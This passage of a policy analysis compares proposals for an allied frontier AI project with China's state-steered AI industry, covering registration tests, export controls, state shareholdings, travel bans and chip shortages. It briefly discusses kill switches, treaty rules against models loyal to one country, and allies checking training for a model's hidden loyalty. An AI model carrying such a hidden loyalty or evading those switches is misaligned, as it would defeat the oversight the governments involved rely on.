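Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten China less than an American one, because the United States could not easily persuade its partners to join a surprise attack and the partners' shared paperwork could also reassure outsiders. This is plausible if the partners really must agree. But China might see a project that combined America's allies, kept the best chips for itself and told everyone else to stop as a blockade. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an alliance that doubled both America's lead and the enmity between the rivals would leave no more room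 for caution than before. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with a rival network that stayed tiny, but China is a far stronger competitor in AI.

### Why anyone would join now

In late 2026 the leading developers have little reason to join a joint project. Belfield wrote when it seemed that a single cluster might soon cost too much for any company, but AI-related investment in the United States came close to $600 billion in 2026 without such a project. Under MacAskill's plan, an international organisation would own the models, and Anthropic's shareholders would probably not welcome the company becoming a contractor. Companies also have a less restrictive option in their planned standards body, which would be modelled on the one American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

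The American government can already test and sometimes delay new models while private investors pay for them. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing received their 10% share free, the United States would have to contribute 52 of every 90 dollars, or $578 billion, for 52% of the profits. This would cost it less than funding a state project alone, but far more than the current arrangement, which costs it almost nothing.

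The other incentives MacAskill describes are more persuasive. Allies could promise the United States the first supply of scarce chips, and talented researchers might prefer a multinational project to an American one. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines. Their threat to build a rival project is weaker. Belfield mentions a European proposal worth €100 billion over five to seven years, or at most €20 billion a year. MacAskill concedes that many of these demands are unrealistic today, but thinks they would become realistic if political leaders came to believe that AI was about to improve explosively. He expects a less dramatic outlook to prevail.

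American policy has moved in another direction. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House has created a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry out its voluntary accord with six companies, and may let the industry regulate itself. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a declaration on AI in science. Its aims include wider access to computing for researchers (Prokerala, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026), but it does not provide for building frontier models together.

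On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called for compulsory testing and a possible international body to set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included the leaders of four of MacAskill's nine founding countries: Canada, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, Britain and Japan did not sign. The signatories asked for joint supervision, which is closer to Belfield's international agency than to a joint developer.

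### What would bind the United States

A dominant member could escape many of the checks in either plan. Enforcing MacAskill's draft treaty counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block enforcement against itself, including of the promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. A better draft would exclude the accused country from that vote.

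The kill switches in every data centre do not depend on a vote in the same way, because the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to them. But half the computing power would be on American territory, where the switches would be as vulnerable as those in Bostrom's proposal. Letting any one government use its switch alone would also risk needless shutdowns. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance of using its switch wrongly in a given year, the chance of a needless shutdown that year would be about 17%.

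Allies' bargaining power also declines as the project succeeds. Before the United States has enough chips, a Dutch or Japanese refusal to supply equipment could delay the project for years. Once the data centres are full of chips and the AI can do most research itself, an ally that leaves mainly loses its own access. Belfield's right to withdraw would therefore give allies the most leverage at the beginning, when they have the least to object to.

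A check built into the AI is the most likely to last. MacAskill wants rules that prevent the models from being loyal to any single country or person, and changing those rules would be a major decision. A model that refused an unlawful American order would keep refusing it after the allies had lost their leverage over chips. The allies would need their own experts in the training process to make sure the model had no hidden loyalty, and they would have to secure those positions before supplying the equipment.

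## China: private developers steered by the state

China has a hybrid arrangement in which the state is by far the stronger partner. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai own their models and compete for customers, but they find it much harder to leave China than an unhappy ally would find it to leave a joint AI project. The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering" and describes the term as more accurate than nationalization.

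### Registration before release

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required developers to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering the public any service that could influence opinion. In practice this covers most chatbots. The measures also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values".

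A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set numerical pass marks for generative AI models. It listed 31 risks, starting with political ones such as inciting people to overthrow the state. A company had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to answer at least 90% of a sample of them acceptably. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a second list and no more than 5% of those on a third. The third list included questions about China's political system, so a model could not pass by refusing every political question.

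The other risks included discrimination, privacy and trade secrets, but not helping someone make a pathogen or attack a computer network. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, does discuss such weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is guidance and does not set conditions for release.

A second kind of registration began in October 2026, when the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, although public consultation was open for another month, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

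| | Domestic filing | Proposed export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI services for the public in China | Transfer of listed technology abroad, including running models there |
| Main concern | Political and other harmful content | Loss of technology, and misuse such as self-modifying malicious software |
| Leaves out | Models that a company uses only internally | Use through websites and apps; technology already public |

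Neither system would catch a developer that kept a dangerous model in China for its own research. The export rules cover dangerous capabilities, but mainly when the technology is about to leave the country.

### Party channels and state shares

Chinese company law requires firms to provide what a Communist Party organisation needs to operate inside them. In 2018, after regulators closed one of ByteDance's apps, the company's founder publicly apologised. He promised to strengthen the party's work in the company and to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Very little is public about what party organisations decide at AI developers today.

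Officials also approach companies directly. In July 2026 they met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models and increasing the penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The October proposals were milder, since foreigners could still use the models online. The companies may have persuaded officials that foreign customers were worth keeping, but nobody has published an account of the talks.

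The state also takes small shareholdings with special rights. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. It appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, which gave it far more influence than a 1% stake normally would.

State money in DeepSeek is newer. It may carry no special rights, but DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms. In the autumn of 2026 DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion, some of it from powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. One investor, the state-owned telephone company China Mobile, supplied about 7.7% of the money in a vehicle that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Its indirect stake is therefore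 about 1.3%, worth roughly $1.2 billion.

Chinese start-ups have few ways to avoid state-linked investors, which supplied more than 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026).

### Chips and government contracts

The government can influence which chips developers use and who has access to the large state-owned data centres. The Cairo Review notes that the agency that oversees central state companies is pushing them to build more computing capacity, and that the current five-year plan provides for leasing out this capacity and for a national system to monitor and direct it.

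State help can come with instructions. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese electronics company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. Training kept failing for technical reasons, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. The attempt delayed the model's release.

Government procurement gives developers customers and sometimes data. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's model to help with official paperwork. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a district can use the model without paying the company. Such use therefore gives the state less financial power over DeepSeek than a large contract would give it over a company that sells access to its models.

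The best research on Chinese procurement concerns an older technology, facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares government contracts with records of local protests. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial recognition, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more products for both government and commercial customers, and were more likely to export. This is very close to what critics of hybrids predict, because the state gained a tool of repression and its suppliers gained business. It also suggests that working for an authoritarian state does not necessarily make a company less inventive.

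Military procurement is less well documented. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies openly use Claude and other American models. But in January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, alleging that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military.

### Engineers and foreign buyers

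China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also needed official approval to go abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer, according to *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint. In September, the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, as relayed in Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026).

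A new regulation gave the government a firmer legal basis for exit bans. Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments may stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Other exit bans in the same article last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit. The regulation took effect on 15 September, and Timewell (2026) had found no reported use of this power by 6 November.

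The state exercises similar control over foreign investment. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. While Chinese authorities investigated the deal, they barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. On 27 April 2026 China's main planning agency prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it, although money had already been paid and Manus employees had joined Meta. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, data and key people come from, so moving its headquarters abroad offers little protection.

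Around the same time, agencies told Moonshot AI and another developer, StepFun, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Quartz (2026). A founder who can't easily sell to foreigners, take their money or travel will depend more on investors and officials at home.

### Why Beijing has not taken over the developers

A government with all these powers gains little from formal ownership. The Cairo Review argues that it could also lose a good deal, because China's AI industry depends on young engineers, commercial customers and fierce competition between companies. A state laboratory might get the most chips but lose its best researchers and spend its time reporting to officials. The government seems to recognise this danger, since policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support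 for private firms. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 also affirms the place of private companies in the economy.

DeepSeek succeeded before public investors backed it, and no ministry had to pick it in advance. Its founder's hedge fund paid for the model that made it famous in January 2025, and it completed its first outside financing round only in June 2026, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

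The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider tougher measures if an indispensable developer resisted guidance, a model caused a major incident or there were a threat of war over Taiwan. An American breakthrough or a merger of Western developers could have the same effect. Even then, Beijing would probably try tighter licences, compulsory government access and partnerships with state companies before seizing a developer.

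### State direction and innovation

Chinese models now perform close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Amazon has plenty of chips and no party organisation to satisfy, so a lag of a few months is by itself weak evidence about the effects of a political system.

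The three-month figure may somewhat understate China's lag, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. The lag also varies by skill, and the research group Epoch AI found it to be about twice as long in cyber security (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

A shortage of advanced chips handicaps Chinese developers much more obviously than state direction does. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. American export controls keep most of Nvidia's best chips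 out of China.

A rough calculation shows how large a lag the shortage could explain. Suppose the leaders use five times as much computing power each year to train their best models, and that nothing else affects quality. A developer with a quarter of the leaders' computing power would then be ln 4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.86 years behind, or about ten months. With only 7%, it would be about twenty months behind. Two data centres are a poor measure of two industries, but even the smaller shortfall implies a longer lag than Raschka found.

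Chinese developers must therefore be making up much of the difference through better algorithms, learning from American models or using chips abroad. The chip shortage is more than enough to explain the lag, so the lag is not clear evidence that state direction has done harm. It could still have done harm, since Chinese companies might have caught up entirely without state direction. The two causes also overlap, because officials worsened the shortage for DeepSeek when they pressed it to train on Huawei chips, even if the policy helps China produce better chips later.

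The most intrusive measures are also too recent for their effects to appear in benchmark scores. Travel limits may persuade ambitious engineers to leave China early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict, and China could lose many of them before the loss affected its models. Public money might also discourage risky projects, because officials have to answer for losses. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a debate over this tension between risk and innovation. The Cairo Review likewise describes the main danger for China as gradual over-steering, with each new control making experiments a little harder.

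### Effects on racing and misuse

Beijing could probably stop Chinese developers from racing each other more easily than Washington could stop American ones. It can tell every company to delay a dangerous step, whereas American developers faced an antitrust suit after their leaders publicly supported a slowdown. A government that can command its developers could also make a broad promise to a foreign rival.

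So far, China has mostly used its powers to catch up. State investors finance larger training runs, and the travel limits are meant partly to keep know-how from the United States. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Chinese officials because it could be used for cyber attacks, but also led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. Domestic registration, like the American release controls, does not slow training.

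The US and Chinese governments have shown some restraint. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. These steps could prevent a misunderstanding, but they don't limit what either side trains. The Cairo Review warns that each government sees the other's influence over its own companies as preparation for conflict. Chinese analysts, for instance, have taken the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private safety commitments constrain it.

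China's rules are strict about what a chatbot may say but much less clear about what it may help customers do. Filters can address both, since they may block bomb instructions along with political criticism. But a downloaded model can run without the developer's filters, and registering a model does not make it possible to recall downloaded copies. The proposed export controls exempt technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so they would do little about a dangerous model that a company had already published.

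### Checks on the state

Chinese companies have some influence because they can withhold a model or argue with officials in private. But if the state can force a company to agree 95% of the time, the chance of abuse in the earlier joint-veto example is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or 0.0955, barely below the 0.1 under state control alone.

The courts offer little help. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the decision on Manus was a single sentence without an explanation. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) explains that companies cannot ask a court to review such prohibitions. People barred from leaving the country should receive the reasons in writing and be told how to challenge the decision. However, Article 6 of the new regulation allows officials to withhold this information if sharing it could affect national security, which is likely to be the reason for restricting an AI researcher.

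In the United States, Congress has also barred courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a foreign takeover on security grounds, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the affected company must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. The two countries differ much more when a domestic developer is in dispute with the government. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, criticised it in public and won one of its two cases. A Chinese developer that refused to help with surveillance would have no independent judge to turn to, and Chinese newspapers could not freely report its refusal.

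The government's control still has some practical limits. It wants economic growth, foreign customers and engineers who choose to stay, and it would lose some of each by treating companies too harshly. Once a model's weights are published, people outside China can also use it without Beijing's permission. These limits protect the industry much better than they protect Chinese citizens under AI surveillance by the state.

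China's lack of independent checks also makes its promises harder to believe. If the Chinese government agreed to halt a type of training but secretly continued, a Chinese journalist or employee who exposed it would take an enormous personal risk. The state's power to command its developers makes an agreement easier to reach, but foreign governments would need their own way to verify compliance.

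### Lessons for countries with independent courts and press

China's experience suggests that compulsory registration need not seriously harm an AI industry. Its regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. A democracy could adopt a similar system but replace the political questions with tests of whether a model helps with biological and cyber attacks, and let a court review any refusal. It would also have to cover models used only inside a company, which China's filing system leaves out. Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder than checking answers to a list of questions, so China's speed at registering chatbots is not a reliable guide to how long the tests would take.

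China's domestic test has been more open than American practice in that anyone could read its list of risks and pass marks, whereas the White House had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models by mid-October 2026. Small Chinese developers therefore knew more than small American ones about what their models had to pass.

As with Intel, the size of the state's stake in ByteDance is a poor measure of its influence. The 1% stake matters because the state also controls licences, travel, the courts and much of the available capital. A democratic government with a 1% stake would have much less power over a company unless it also acquired many of those powers.

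Travel bans would be the hardest of China's tools to copy. A researcher could challenge one in a country with independent courts, and the publicity might drive others to leave before they became important enough to restrict. A government could instead offer security clearances to staff who accept some limits in return for access to sensitive work.

Courts and newspapers protect companies only if someone can use them in time. Anthropic could object publicly when Fable 5 was restricted, which is far more than Manus's founders could do in China, but its customers still lost access to the product for 18 days.
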